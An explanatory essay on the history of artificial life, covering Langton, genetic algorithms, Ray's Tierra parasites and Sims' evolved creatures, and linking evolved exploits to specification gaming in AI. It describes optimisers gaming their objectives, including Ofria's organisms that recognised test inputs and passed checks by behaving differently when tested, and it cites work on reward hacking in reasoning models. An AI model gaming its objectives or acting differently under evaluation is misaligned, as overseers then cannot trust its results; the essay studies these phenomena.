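# How artificial life researchers valued surprise, and how they read evolved exploits

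## What did artificial life researchers want evolution in a computer to do?

Artificial life is the study of life through man-made systems that replicate, evolve or otherwise behave like organisms. Christopher Langton named the field and organised its first workshop, held in September 1987 at the Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In his report for the *Whole Earth Review*, Langton counted 160 participants, including computer scientists, biologists, physicists and anthropologists. They spent five days showing one another self-reproducing automata, mathematical models of the origin of life, and programs in which populations evolved. Yaeger (1990) reported in *Artificial Life II Conference Report* that about 340 scientists and "quite a number of journalists" attended the next conference, in February 1990.

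In *Narratives of Artificial Life*, the literary scholar Katherine Hayles describes how the field is usually divided by material. "Wetware" researchers work with biological molecules in test tubes, "hardware" researchers build robots, and "software" researchers write programs that run evolutionary or other lifelike processes. Evolution in a computer belongs mostly to the software branch.

Langton's case for the field, in *Artificial Life*, started from the fact that all the life biologists can examine is based on carbon chemistry and shares a common descent. Nobody can therefore tell which of its features any living thing must have and which are accidents of one planet's history. Since alien organisms are unlikely to turn up soon, Langton concluded that the only way to get more examples is to make them. He called the one known example "life-as-we-know-it" and the much larger range of possible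 cases "life-as-it-could-be". His model was synthetic chemistry, in which chemists learned a good deal of theory and gained useful materials by making compounds that do not occur in nature.

He also distinguished the field from artificial intelligence, which he thought had pursued intelligent solutions rather than intelligent behaviour. Artificial life was "not primarily concerned with building systems that reach some sort of solution". He was interested in the behaviour itself, wherever it led, and a researcher who shares that view has little reason to be disappointed by the outcome.

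Artificial life researchers built from the bottom up. They wrote simple rules for many small parts, let the parts interact, and wrote no rule for the whole. One exhibit in 1987 was a film by the programmer Craig Reynolds of birdlike figures called boids. Each boid had a few instructions, such as to look out for obstacles, to avoid bumping into its neighbours and to stay near them. The boids flew as a flock, and when the flock met a pillar it divided and passed on both sides. One boid hit the pillar, fluttered for a moment and struggled along behind. Nobody had plotted that, as Kevin Kelly wrote in a caption to Langton's report.

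Researchers call a system's behaviour emergent when it is not evident from the rules given to the system's parts. In *A New Definition of Artificial Life*, Langton repeated his statement from the 1987 proceedings that emergent behaviour was the key concept of the field. At the workshop, many of the bottom-up models drew spontaneous applause, while few if any of the models with rules for the whole system did. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from what one expected, and they stress that it is part of the experimenter's subjective experience. Emergence is instead claimed as a property of the system, but artificial life researchers often treated their own surprise as a sign of it.

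### Models of life, or new life

Artificial life researchers had two different ambitions. Weak artificial life uses computers to model the life that biologists already know, without claiming that the models are alive. Strong artificial life aims to make new living things. Silverman and Bullock (2004) trace the division back to the title of the first conference, which named both the synthesis and the simulation of living systems. They suggest that the division may have been meant to echo the older one between strong and weak artificial intelligence.

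Langton was on the strong side, but about a decade after the workshop he conceded that there seemed to be a barrier between any artefact, however complex, and the rich and robust behaviour of organisms. To get past it, he distinguished two senses of the word "make". A carpenter makes a table by putting separate pieces together, and the table's purpose comes from the carpenter. A cell makes another cell by growing and dividing, and on Langton's account the new cell's purpose is its own. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown in the late 1940s that people could make, in the carpenter's sense, machines that go on to make themselves in the cell's sense. Langton argued that, with natural selection added, such machines could acquire purposes that no engineer had given them. In the strong programme, evolution was therefore supposed to give machines purposes of their own, which a designer could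 not put in by hand.

In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, Ronald and Sipper describe strong artificial life as "as yet unattained". They also identify work that fits neither label well, in which a researcher explores a loosely defined problem. For example, a researcher might set up an evolving population to study flocking without an exact description of the flocking that should result.

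Artificial life researchers also hoped that evolution would produce useful programs they could not work out how to write. *Perpetual Novelty*, a report on the 1990 conference, lists four reasons Langton gave for pursuing the subject, and one is about engineering complex software: "if you can't build it, you can evolve it." This hope is much more ordinary than the wish for new life, and it is hard to reconcile with Langton's remark about not being concerned with solutions, but many people in the field held both.

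### How evolution runs on bit strings

Evolution requires replication (things get copied), variation (the copies sometimes differ from the originals) and selection (some variants leave more copies than others). When all three happen to programs or data inside a computer, the result is digital evolution. Lehman and colleagues treat it as real evolution rather than an imitation, since the definition does not require DNA or any other particular material.

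The most common method in early artificial life was the genetic algorithm, which John Holland devised at the University of Michigan in the 1960s. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe it in four steps: create a random population, calculate each member's fitness, apply selection and the genetic operators to produce a new population, and repeat from the second step. The main operators are crossover, which swaps parts of two parents, and mutation, which changes single positions at random.

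Five strings of six bits each are enough to show the procedure. A string's score is the number of 1s in it, and the two highest-scoring strings in each generation become the parents of the next.

| Generation | String | Where it came from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 010010 | random | 2 |
| 1 | 110100 | random | 3 |
| 1 | 000100 | random | 1 |
| 1 | 011011 | random | 4 |
| 1 | 100010 | random | 2 |
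| 2 | 011011 | exact copy of the best parent | 4 |
| 2 | 011100 | first half of 011011, second half of 110100 | 3 |
| 2 | 110011 | first half of 110100, second half of 011011 | 4 |
| 2 | 111011 | copy of 011011 with the first bit flipped | 5 |
| 2 | 110000 | copy of 110100 with the fourth bit flipped | 2 |

The average score rises from 2.4 to 3.6 and the best score from 4 to 5. One mutation helped and the other did harm, but the harmful one will not be passed on because 110000 will not be among the next two parents. With more rounds, 111111 will usually appear, even though the programmer wrote only a way to tell better strings from worse ones and no instructions for building a good one.

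With only six bits, the programmer knows the answer beforehand. But the same loop can run on several thousand bits that describe the body of a simulated animal, with the score based on the distance the animal travels instead of the number of 1s. The programmer then no longer knows what a high-scoring string will look like.

### Breeding and nature

The count of 1s is an explicit fitness function, a score the researcher writes to decide which individuals reproduce. Lehman and colleagues compare this to horse breeders choosing which animals to mate because they want faster or smaller horses. If the aim is a robot that walks, an obvious fitness function is how far the robot gets before it falls, and the controllers that take it farthest become parents. *Creativity in Evolution*, a paper on open-ended evolution, describes most artificial evolutionary systems as tools for optimisation under a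 fitness function that comes from outside the system.

In nature, no breeder chooses which organisms reproduce, and those that manage to do so are represented in the next generation. A researcher can set up the same situation in a computer by writing rules for a world without scoring the organisms in it. Fitness is then implicit, meaning that it is just success at replicating in that world. In Tierra, the best-known early system of this sort, self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time.

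Mitchell and Forrest give a fuller example in a model by David Ackley and Michael Littman. Simulated agents move about a grid that contains food, predators and hiding places. Each agent has a store of energy, which it must replenish by eating, and can reproduce once the store is large enough. It inherits two small neural networks, one that rates how good its situation is and one that chooses its next move. During its life, it uses the ratings to adjust the second network. The program never scores agents to choose which ones reproduce. Ackley and Littman did measure how long populations lasted before extinction, but only to compare experiments. Mitchell and Forrest call this kind of fitness "endogenous" and say it distinguishes many artificial life models from engineering uses of the same algorithm, where fitness is "exogenous".

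Langton reported, and clearly shared, a consensus among participants in 1987 that rigid environments specified in advance led to rigid and predictable evolution, and that the fitness function "must itself be an emergent property of the system". Many artificial life models were meant to achieve open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new kinds of things without settling on a final result. Bedau, in *Artificial Life*, contrasts this with most neural network research of the period, which aimed for a system to learn its task and then stop changing. An explicit score tends to work against open-endedness, because a population of strings that has reached 111111 can't improve its score any further.

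Some systems are hard to classify. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins brought a program called *The Blind Watchmaker* to the 1987 workshop. It drew a set of slightly different offspring on the screen and let the user pick which one to breed from. The program had no formula for fitness, but the user acted as a breeder and chose offspring according to taste.

### When a result counts as an exploit

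Suppose the routine that copies the six-bit strings occasionally writes a 7 by mistake instead of a bit, and the scoring routine adds up whatever digits it finds. The string 700000 now scores 7, which beats 111111, and its descendants will soon fill the population. The researcher wanted strings full of 1s and wrote "add the digits" because that counts the 1s as long as strings contain only 0s and 1s.

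The string 700000 is an evolved exploit, an evolved result that does well by the rules as written but not in the way the researcher intended. It counts as an exploit only because the researcher wanted 1s. Without that wish, it would just be the string that leaves the most copies, and a naturalist might admire it. Biologists do say that a parasite exploits its host, but they mean that it lives at the host's expense, not that it has defeated anyone's plan. The parasites that evolved in Tierra exploited other programs in the biologists' sense.

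Exploits can also occur without an explicit fitness function, because a researcher may have an intention without writing it down as a score. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria wanted to prevent self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He had the system test each new mutant in isolation and delete any that replicated faster than its parent. After a while, replication rates rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed. This was an exploit by Ofria's standard, even though slow replication was not part of any score.

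Langton's two senses of "make" help explain why the idea of an exploit had so little place in strong artificial life. When we call a result an exploit, we judge it by its maker's purpose, as we would judge a table. Researchers in strong artificial life were trying to produce things with purposes of their own, so a gap between what they wanted and what evolved could look like progress.

AI safety researchers, who work on preventing AI systems from doing harm, use a broader term that includes evolved exploits: specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Its opening example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designers wanted a robot arm to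 stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. No population evolved in this case, but as with the string 700000, the result met the stated objective without achieving what the designers wanted.

"Reward hacking" is a common name for specification gaming, but some recent work separates the terms. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) associates reward hacking with what models learn during training, and studies specification gaming in models already working on a task.

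### One result, two descriptions

Lehman and colleagues use a standard definition of creativity, in which a result must be both original and effective. Whether a result is effective depends on the goal it is judged against. In the early 1990s the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims, hoping for creatures that walked, scored simulated creatures on their speed over the ground. He got tall, rigid ones that toppled over, which were original and effective by his score but useless as walkers.

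Krakovna and colleagues make the same point about learning programs. They call specification gaming "a good sign" for somebody developing a learning algorithm, because it shows that the algorithm can find unexpected ways to reach the objective it was given, but a fault for somebody who needs the blocks stacked. They place the flipped block on a spectrum with Move 37, which startled experts in 2016 and helped DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo win the game, and they admit they have no objective way of telling the two kinds of solution apart. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a successor to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, Dharna, Lu and colleagues also trace breakthroughs and exploits to the same process of optimisation. They hold that the difference between "productive surprise and dangerous failure" becomes critical once systems move from toy problems to the real world.

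Artificial life researchers had goals for evolution. Sims had one, Ofria had one, and so did everyone who hoped to evolve software they could not build. They saw the difference between what they had asked for and what they had wanted, often before anyone in AI safety did. A lack of goals therefore doesn't explain why they might call a result that exposed this difference a discovery, while AI safety researchers might call it a warning.

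## Why did the parasites in Tierra count as a success?

Thomas Ray, the ecologist who wrote Tierra, had studied tropical rain forests for about fifteen years. As a graduate student at Harvard, he asked a man playing Go alone to explain the game. The man, who worked at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, mentioned that a computer program could copy itself. Ray (1993) recalls in *How I created life in a virtual universe* that he immediately imagined adding errors to the copying and getting evolution. He knew nothing about computers at the time, but about ten years later he bought one and learned how it worked.

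Ray wanted to synthesise life rather than simulate it, which puts him on the strong side of artificial life. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) says he would call a system living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. He adds that synthetic life should evolve structures or processes that its creator neither designed nor preconceived. That condition makes the creator's lack of foresight part of the test, so the parasites were evidence of success only because Ray had not planned them.

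Other researchers with similar ambitions were trying to get replication to start by itself in a soup of simple parts. Ray skipped that stage and began with a replicator he had written by hand. He modeled his work on the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new kinds of animals that he dates to 600 million years ago.

### A world without a task

Tierra is a simulated computer. One benefit of the simulation is that it keeps the evolving programs from spreading to real computers. Tierra's memory, which Ray calls the soup, holds 60,000 instructions. The self-copying programs, or "creatures", have no assigned task. Each occupies a block of the soup and has its own processor, with a few registers, which are slots for addresses and numbers, and a pointer to its next instruction.

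Ordinary programs are brittle, meaning that almost any random change breaks them. Ray's first remedy was a very small language. In most machine languages, an instruction includes numbers, such as the address of a piece of data, and each different number makes a different instruction. Some versions of the language used in the programming game Core War have only ten operations, but Ray calculated that they amount to about 10¹¹ instructions once the numbers are included. His own language has 32 instructions, none of which includes a number. A creature that needs the number 4 has to make it by setting a register to 1 and shifting the bit left twice.

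His second remedy was addressing by template, an idea he took from the way proteins bind to matching surfaces wherever they meet them. A jump in ordinary machine code gives an exact address, but a jump in Tierra is followed by a short pattern made from two kinds of do-nothing instruction, written 0 and 1. The system then looks for the nearest complementary pattern, with the 0s and 1s swapped, so a jump followed by 0001 goes to the nearest 1110. The search ends after a set distance, usually 200 to 400 instructions, but it can continue past the edge of the creature.

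Two parts of Tierra's operating system, the slicer and the reaper, control which creatures run and which die. The slicer gives each creature a short turn in rotation. The researcher can make all turns equally long, which favours short creatures because they finish a copy sooner, or proportional to size, so that length makes no difference. The reaper starts removing creatures from the top of a queue when the soup is about 80 per cent full. Newborn creatures join at the bottom, and a creature moves up when it makes an error, so the old and the faulty tend to die first.

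Mutation comes from three sources. Bits flip at random throughout the soup, about once for every 10,000 instructions that the system runs. Copying also flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Finally, instructions sometimes execute incorrectly, so that an instruction to add one adds two or nothing.

In Tierra, only the creature that owns a block of memory can change its contents, but any creature can read its neighbour's code and even execute it. This would be a security hole on a shared work computer, but Ray compared it to a semi-permeable cell membrane.

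### One flipped bit

The ancestor of everything in Tierra is a creature of 80 instructions named 0080aaa. The number gives a creature's length, and the letters give the order in which creatures of that length appeared. Ray wrote the ancestor to debug the simulator, and it can do nothing except copy itself. Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, prints its code in full, and the parts that matter for the first parasite are these:

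| Position | Contents | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 1111 | label for the beginning |
| 16–20 | search forward, with 0001 | finds the nearest 1110, to locate the end |
| 28–32 | call, with 0011 | runs the routine labelled 1100 |
| 40–43 | 1100 | label for the copy routine |
| 44–74 | the copy routine | copies instructions one at a time |
| 75–78 | 1110 | label for the end |
| 79 | spacer | separates the creature from the next one |

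The ancestor first measures itself. It finds its beginning, then searches forward for the pattern 1110, which is at positions 75–78. Including the spacer, its length is 80 instructions. It requests an empty block of 80 from the system, calls the copy routine to fill it, and releases the copy as an independent creature.

Suppose a mutation flips the last bit of instruction 42, which is the third digit of the copy routine's label. The digit changes from 0 to 1, so the label reads 1110 instead of 1100. The forward search stops there, 35 positions too early, and the creature measures its length as 45 instructions. It allocates a block of 45 and copies instructions 0 to 44 into it. The resulting offspring, 0045aaa, has no working copy routine.

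When the parasite 0045aaa reaches the call at position 28, it has no 1100 template of its own to jump to, so the search continues into the surrounding memory. If an intact 80-instruction program is close enough, 0045aaa's processor runs that neighbour's copy routine. The routine copies whatever block the registers point to, and since these are the parasite's registers, it copies the parasite and then returns control to it. The host loses nothing directly, but it now has a competitor that has to copy only 45 instructions instead of 80.

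The parasite cannot take over completely. When hosts become scarce, most parasites cannot reach a copy routine. Their calls fail, the errors push them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. Ray found that the two populations rose and fell in cycles that ecologists also see in predators and prey. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million Tierran instructions on his laptop, which ran about 12 million an hour.

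### From parasites to cheaters

Some creatures of 79 instructions were resistant to parasites. Ray tested one type, 0079aab, by placing a single parasite, 0045aaa, between two 0079aab creatures in an otherwise empty soup. The parasite reproduced a little and then disappeared, whereas it coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. The journalist Steven Levy (1992) explains in *Artificial Life: The Quest for a New Creation* that the resistant hosts no longer kept a record of their size and location, and that a parasite running their code lost the record of its own. The host had to measure itself again for every copy, but this slowed it down less than the parasites had.

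Parasites 51 instructions long later invaded populations of 79-instruction organisms. One of these parasites, 0051aao, was a direct descendant of 0045aaa in which seven instructions of unknown origin had replaced instruction 39. Ray also tested the fourteen other 51-instruction organisms that had appeared earlier, and none could invade. He wrote only that 0051aao had evidently evolved some way around the hosts' immunity. According to Levy, the new parasites could measure themselves again.

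A different kind of host ended this phase. It was as long as the ancestor, but in 0080gai, the example Ray analysed, 19 of the 80 instructions were different. When a parasite's processor runs this host's copy routine, the routine sends it to the host's own reproduction loop instead of back to the parasite. The host's code then writes the host's location and size into the processor's registers, and the processor makes copies of the host from then on. Ray called such creatures hyper-parasites. They drove the parasites to extinction at around 550 million instructions, and Ray told Levy that he had not expected to see parasites again.

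With the parasites gone, the soup filled with close relatives, and creatures evolved that could replicate only in groups. One of these, 0061acg, must return to its own beginning to measure itself, but it jumps to a label found at the end of a creature. This works only if another of its kind lies just before it in memory. The instruction pointer then lands near the end of that neighbour, runs past it and enters 0061acg at the start. Ray thought these creatures benefited from being small. They are 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor, partly because their labels have three digits instead of four. Three digits allow only eight different labels, and sharing jumps helps the creatures cope with the shortage.

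Sharing also let a creature of 27 instructions, 0027aab, exploit these neighbours. It sits between two of them and catches the pointer as it passes from one to the other. It sets the registers to its own location and size, so the next creature's processor copies 0027aab. The sequence from the first parasite to these "cheaters" took about a billion instructions.

### What the parasites did for everyone else

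Parasites also made the soup more diverse. Ray ran a community of hosts in twenty sizes for 30 million instructions with mutation switched off, and only the eight smallest sizes survived. He then repeated the run with one parasite genotype, 0045aaa, added to the community. This time sixteen sizes survived, fifteen of them hosts and one the parasite.

Ray told Levy that the parasite holds back the dominant host, which keeps it from crowding out weaker hosts. Ecologists have described "keystone" predators that have the same effect on their prey. Ray wrote that the result "seems to be" a keystone effect, and a much stronger claim would need more evidence than the two runs he reported, one with the parasite and one without.

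The creatures also kept evolving after Ray turned mutation off to stop evolution. The parasites copied code inaccurately and moved pieces of it from one creature to another, probably because they could not distinguish living code from dead or half-finished code. In his 1993 essay, Ray says his creatures had discovered sex, and comments, "I was no longer in control." He told the story with delight, even though he had wanted evolution to stop, much as Charles Ofria wanted replication rates to stay low in the experiment described earlier.

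### Fitness functions that nobody wrote

Ray's argument for valuing all this started with how genetic algorithms copy individuals. The simulator does the copying, so the researcher has to specify in advance which individuals to copy. Ray concluded that this kind of selection "can never be as creative as natural selection", because the organisms are not free to invent their own fitness functions. When they are free to do so, he expected them to find ways of exploiting one another that no researcher would have thought of.

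Ray uses algae to explain how a program can invent a fitness function. Before there were herbivores, an alga did well if it turned sunlight into new cells efficiently. Then one alga engulfed another. After that, success also depended on catching and digesting other cells and on not getting caught. The same thing happened in Tierra. At first only the speed of copying mattered, because memory and processor time were the only resources in the soup. Once the parasite 0045aaa was common, it also mattered what a host's copy routine did to a parasite's processor. This had made no difference when every creature used its own routine. Each new adaptation changes the conditions for other creatures, and Ray hoped this would make complexity and diversity self-reinforcing. Peter Cariani, who had warned that devices with their own criteria might be no use to us, had classified kinds of emergence, and Ray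 counted these new fitness functions as the hardest kind to achieve.

Ray made the contrast with genetic algorithms to the people who used them. *Welcome to Tom Ray's publications* lists his paper "Is it alive, or is it GA?" in the proceedings of the 1991 International Conference on Genetic Algorithms. The title treats the two as alternatives. Ray had already sided against genetic algorithms in his paper on the synthesis of life, where he wrote that simulations with genes and fitness functions fixed in advance are "dead ended, not alive".

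A fixed score leaves open how a population succeeds, and people who wrote explicit fitness functions got plenty of surprises, but it doesn't let what counts as success change. *Creativity in Evolution* makes this second point about experiments in which two populations evolve against each other. In one such experiment, the resulting algorithms were better and faster than those evolved against a fixed set of tests, but both populations were still playing a game that the researcher had specified. The paper groups Tierra instead with models that have no high-level goal, the oldest it lists being from 1957. Ray was therefore not the first to do without a goal, though he had looked for predecessors and believed there were none.

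Exploitation was an achievement in Tierra because the parasite, 0045aaa, did not fall short of anything Ray had asked for. If somebody had built Tierra to preserve accurate copies of an 80-instruction program, the same events would have been failures. The flipped bit in instruction 42 would be corruption, the parasite would be malware, and the permission to run a neighbour's code would be a security hole to close. Ray needed the ancestor only to get evolution started, and he was glad to see it outdone. He remarked that, compared with its descendants, the creature he had designed was "not a particularly clever one".

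One creature comes closer to being an evolved exploit. Ray let a run continue for fifteen billion instructions, with turns proportional to size so that length would make no difference. At the end he examined a creature named 72etq, which had only 36 instructions but allocated a block of memory for 72 when it reproduced. The slicer measured size by the memory a creature held, so such creatures got twice the processor time that the length of their code warranted. Their copy routine had to count down by two for every instruction it copied, since the count started at 72 and there were only 36 to copy.

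Ray described the doubling as an adaptation that brought the creatures twice as much energy, whereas an engineer who wanted turns to be fair would have repaired the slicer. He gave more attention to another feature of 72etq, a technique human programmers call unrolling the loop. The creature copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, which reduced overhead. Ray thought nobody would write the code in such a muddled style unless "very intoxicated", but he admired the technique.

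Ray did use engineering terms when his purpose was practical. Thearling and Ray (1997) extended Tierra in the hope of learning how to produce efficient programs for parallel computers. *Evolving Parallel Computation*, their paper on this work, mentions pitfalls in developing the system and says that evolution can take advantage of the system's flaws.

### How people received Tierra

Few people had expected Tierra to work. Ray's colleagues at the University of Delaware, who had already voted against giving him tenure, laughed when he presented the idea in a seminar. In October 1989, he visited the artificial life group in New Mexico, where Christopher Langton and most of the others told him that machine code was too brittle to evolve. Only Steen Rasmussen, who was running similar experiments, had full faith in the approach. Because he took the sceptics seriously, Ray expected to spend years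 redesigning the computer and writing better creatures for it.

Ray first ran the ancestor freely on the night of 3 January 1990. "All hell broke loose," he wrote in his 1993 essay. His research shifted from designing creatures to observing them, and he told Levy that he never had to write another one. The parasites were also a success because they showed that machine code could evolve at all. In his 1992 paper, Ray called overcoming the brittleness of machine code the most significant accomplishment of his work so far.

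Ray was surprised more by how quickly and easily parasites evolved than by the fact that they did. He told Levy that the result was what he had wanted "in my wildest dreams", and an ecologist hoping for an ecology has presumably thought of parasites. It still counted as surprise by Lehman and colleagues' definition, because he had expected much less than he had hoped for.

Levy reports that the colleagues who had refused Ray tenure spent hours in his office watching the bars on his screen, and that he got tenure after all. IBM awarded him $15,000 in a supercomputing competition. In a covering note to a draft paper, Ray (1992) listed 22 talks between September 1991 and June 1992, at universities including Harvard and Yale and at companies including IBM and Texas Instruments. The biologist Graham Bell called Tierra "the first logical demonstration of the validity of the Darwinian theory of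 evolution". Bell argued that many people doubt evolution is even logically possible, and that one could now show them the output of a program. But when an official at the Air Force Office of Scientific Research passed the work around, some responses came close to ridicule.

The press liked the parasites best. *Digital Darwinism* (1992), in the University of Delaware's magazine, the Messenger, reported that synthetic organisms had evolved into "cheaters, freeloaders, good neighbors". In August 1991, the *New York Times* described a new debate among scientists about where life begins. The *Whole Earth Review* printed Levy's account with Kevin Kelly's review of the personal computer version of Tierra, which the magazine advertised to readers as desktop artificial life.

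Ray encouraged this way of talking. His 1993 essay describes hosts that trick their parasites, relatives that become trusting, and cheaters that violate that trust. These words, which would be complaints in a story about a faulty program, helped readers see a soup of machine code as a community with a history.

### How much had Ray built in?

The Oxford ecologist Robert May found Tierra stimulating, but Highfield (1993) reports in *Life, but not as we know it* that he worried the conclusions were "perhaps inadvertently built into the program" and the findings might not be robust. Ray answered that he was "not clever enough" to have built in such a rich ecology and so long a race between hosts and parasites. He also denied having designed the ancestor to mutate in a way that would lead to these results.

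This is a good answer to a charge of deliberately rigging the experiment, but May had said "inadvertently". A designer can settle a result without noticing, as the first parasite shows. The label for the copy routine and the label for the end happen to differ by one digit, so a single flipped bit was enough to produce 0045aaa. The parasite could survive only because Ray had let his creatures run each other's code. He said himself that the operating system and the instruction set determine which relationships between creatures are possible, including that of parasite and host.

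The pressure on size is harder to dismiss. Thearling and Ray acknowledge that giving all creatures roughly equal processor time selects strongly for shortness, even though the system never calculates a score. A creature can become much shorter by leaving out its copy routine, as the parasites did. Ray had studied ecology in detail only in communities where he had set the slicer to favour small creatures. Other settings gave different results, and in one run that favoured large creatures, genomes grew to more than 23,000 instructions. Ray therefore did part of the selecting himself when he chose the length of a turn.

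Still, a preference for short programs does not explain hyper-parasites, which were as long as the ancestor. Ray's rules made them possible but did not specify them, and the later steps of the arms race depended on which creatures were already present. Ray could point to repetition as evidence of robustness, since parasites and the arms race that followed them appeared in run after run. Thearling and Ray later carried out more than sixty runs with a new, two-processor ancestor, and described a typical one in which parasites appeared again. But all these runs used closely related languages. Ray admitted in 1992 that he did not know which features of his first design were essential, because it had worked at once. By 1993 he was writing that he had left an "indelible stamp" on his creatures, though evolution had gradually blurred it.

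The second objection is that Tierra settled down, and the evidence comes from Ray's own papers. When he repeated one run with the same settings but different random numbers, the creatures shrank to a certain length each time and then stopped shrinking, however long he waited. The best run reached 22 instructions, and others stuck at 27 or 30. The 22-instruction creature was 5.75 times as efficient as the ancestor, needing 146 processor cycles for its first copy instead of 839, but it never evolved in the runs that stuck at 30. Highfield's article describes the community as having "evolved into a corner". When size made no difference, creatures stayed about 80 instructions long while hundreds of millions of instructions or more were executed, and then moved to lengths between 400 and 800 within another one or two million. Ray had not seen a community move from there to another stable range,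 and two communities died out.

These plateaus are awkward for Ray's argument about fitness functions. Nobody had fixed what success meant in Tierra, yet new ways to succeed stopped appearing. Ray responded that the world was too simple and the computers too slow. He told Highfield that he needed at least ten times the computing power, and preferably a hundred, to evolve creatures made of many cells. The work with Thearling was a first step in that direction. Creatures that started with two processors evolved to use sixteen, and up to 32 where the system allowed it. Beyond 32, more processors no longer seemed to help. All the processors did the same copying job, and the division of labour Ray had hoped for did not appear.

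Ray also wanted Tierra to do useful work. In the 1992 paper, he proposed inserting pieces of ordinary software into the creatures' genomes and allotting the creatures processor time according to how well the software performed. He called this artificial selection, which he had said could never be as creative as nature. Under this scheme, a creature that got double processor time for no extra work, as 72etq did, would have defeated the purpose of the reward.

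## What did Karl Sims do when his creatures cheated?

Karl Sims, who worked at the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, used evolution to address a problem in animation. An animator who sets every position and angle of a moving figure has full control, but the movement may look physically wrong. If the animator instead supplies forces and lets a physics program work out the motion, it will probably look right, but getting the figure to do what the animator wants becomes very difficult. Sims let a genetic algorithm find the forces and design the body. He accepted that the user would lose some control this way, but the user could still guide the results at a higher level by choosing the fitness function.

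Sims published two papers on the system in 1994. One, for the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH, is about creatures that evolved to swim, walk, jump or follow a light. The other, for the fourth artificial life conference, is about pairs of creatures that compete for a cube. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a film of about four minutes, shows examples of both. Unlike Thomas Ray, who had given his programs in Tierra no task, Sims gave each creature a task and a score, so a creature could score well without doing what he wanted.

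### Bodies and brains from one graph

Each of Sims' virtual creatures is made of rigid rectangular blocks connected by joints. Its genome is a directed graph, a set of nodes connected by arrows. Each node describes a kind of block by its size, the type of joint that attaches it to its parent, and how far that joint can turn. Each arrow gives the position, angle and scale at which a child block attaches, and can also mirror the child.

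The program grows the body by starting at one node and following the arrows. A node can point to itself, and a number in the node limits how many copies result. Suppose a node for a body segment points to itself with a limit of three, and also has two arrows to a leg node, one of them mirrored. These two nodes produce three segments with a pair of legs each, or nine blocks. A mutation that lengthens the leg node lengthens all six legs.

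Each node also contains a small network of artificial neurons, so the program copies a leg's circuit whenever it copies the leg. Sensors measure joint angles, contact with surfaces and the direction of a light. The neurons combine these signals using any of 23 functions, including adding, comparing, storing values and producing a regular wave. Their outputs act as muscle forces at the joints. A muscle's maximum strength depends on the cross-section of the blocks it connects, while their weight depends on volume, so strength does not increase in proportion to weight.

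A typical population had 300 creatures. The simulator tested each one for perhaps ten seconds of simulated time, and the best fifth survived. Their offspring filled the other 240 places, and survivors with higher scores had more offspring. Two-fifths of the offspring were mutated copies of one parent, and the rest combined the graphs of two parents. A hundred generations took about three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors. Because a population tended to settle on one way of moving, Sims ran many separate evolutions and looked at the most successful creatures from each.

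### A tower outruns a walker

Sims used "walking" loosely, for any way of moving on land. According to Lehman and colleagues, he first scored creatures on their average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Sims co-authored their collection, so this is his own account, although it appeared more than twenty years later. He had hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion, but he got the tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some of which somersaulted to keep moving for longer.

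An invented example shows why falling creatures won. A rigid tower is 10 metres tall, with its centre of mass halfway up. When it topples, its centre of mass lands about 5 metres to one side. The tower then lies still, but its average speed over a ten-second trial is 0.5 metres per second. A creature that walks at a steady 0.3 metres per second covers only 3 metres in that time. The tower therefore leaves more offspring, and a tower twice as tall would do better still.

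| Creature | Distance in ten seconds | Score if timing starts at once | Score if the creature settles first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| Tower, 10 m tall | 5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0 |
| Tower, 20 m tall | 10 m | 1.0 m/s | 0 |

Towers are also much easier to reach by mutation. Making a block longer means changing one number in one node, and every increase in height raises the score. A walker needs joints, a rhythm and legs that push at the right moments, and half a gait may not raise the score at all. A programmer who evolved similar machines also got a tall stick falling over as a first result, and explains in *Genetic Robots* that simple cheats make it very hard for more interesting machines to compete, because those start out slow.

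Sims still scored creatures on speed, but he let them fall before he started measuring. The simulator first ran each creature without friction or muscle forces until its centre of mass stopped sinking, and then the trial began. In the example, the tower has already fallen by then, so its 5 metres don't count. The walker scores as well as before, as long as it can get going from the position in which it has settled.

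In principle, a tower could still get past this repair by standing squarely on a flat end, staying upright while settling, and then pushing itself over with a muscle. No such creature appears in Sims' papers. Thomas Miconi and Alastair Channon, who rebuilt the system at the University of Birmingham, chose a simpler remedy. In *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, they describe trials of 100 simulated seconds in which they ignored the first eighth. Even if the first eighth counted, longer trials would favour walking. At 0.3 metres per second, the walker in the example overtakes the 10-metre tower after 17 seconds, and over 100 seconds a tower would have to be 60 metres tall to match it.

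### Krcah's jumping creatures

Peter Krcah, of Charles University in Prague, built on Sims' work with a different simulator and bred creatures to jump as high as possible. Lehman and colleagues report that in his first experiments he scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. Occasionally it produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still, because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

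Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now scored nothing, because its bottom block never left the ground. To his surprise, some of the new creatures were extremely tall and had improved their jumps nearly tenfold.

When Sims watched the creatures, he saw that they were somersaulting instead of jumping. Each had a few large blocks, rather like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up as the body turned over. Because the foot was the block that had started lowest, the somersault counted as an enormous jump.

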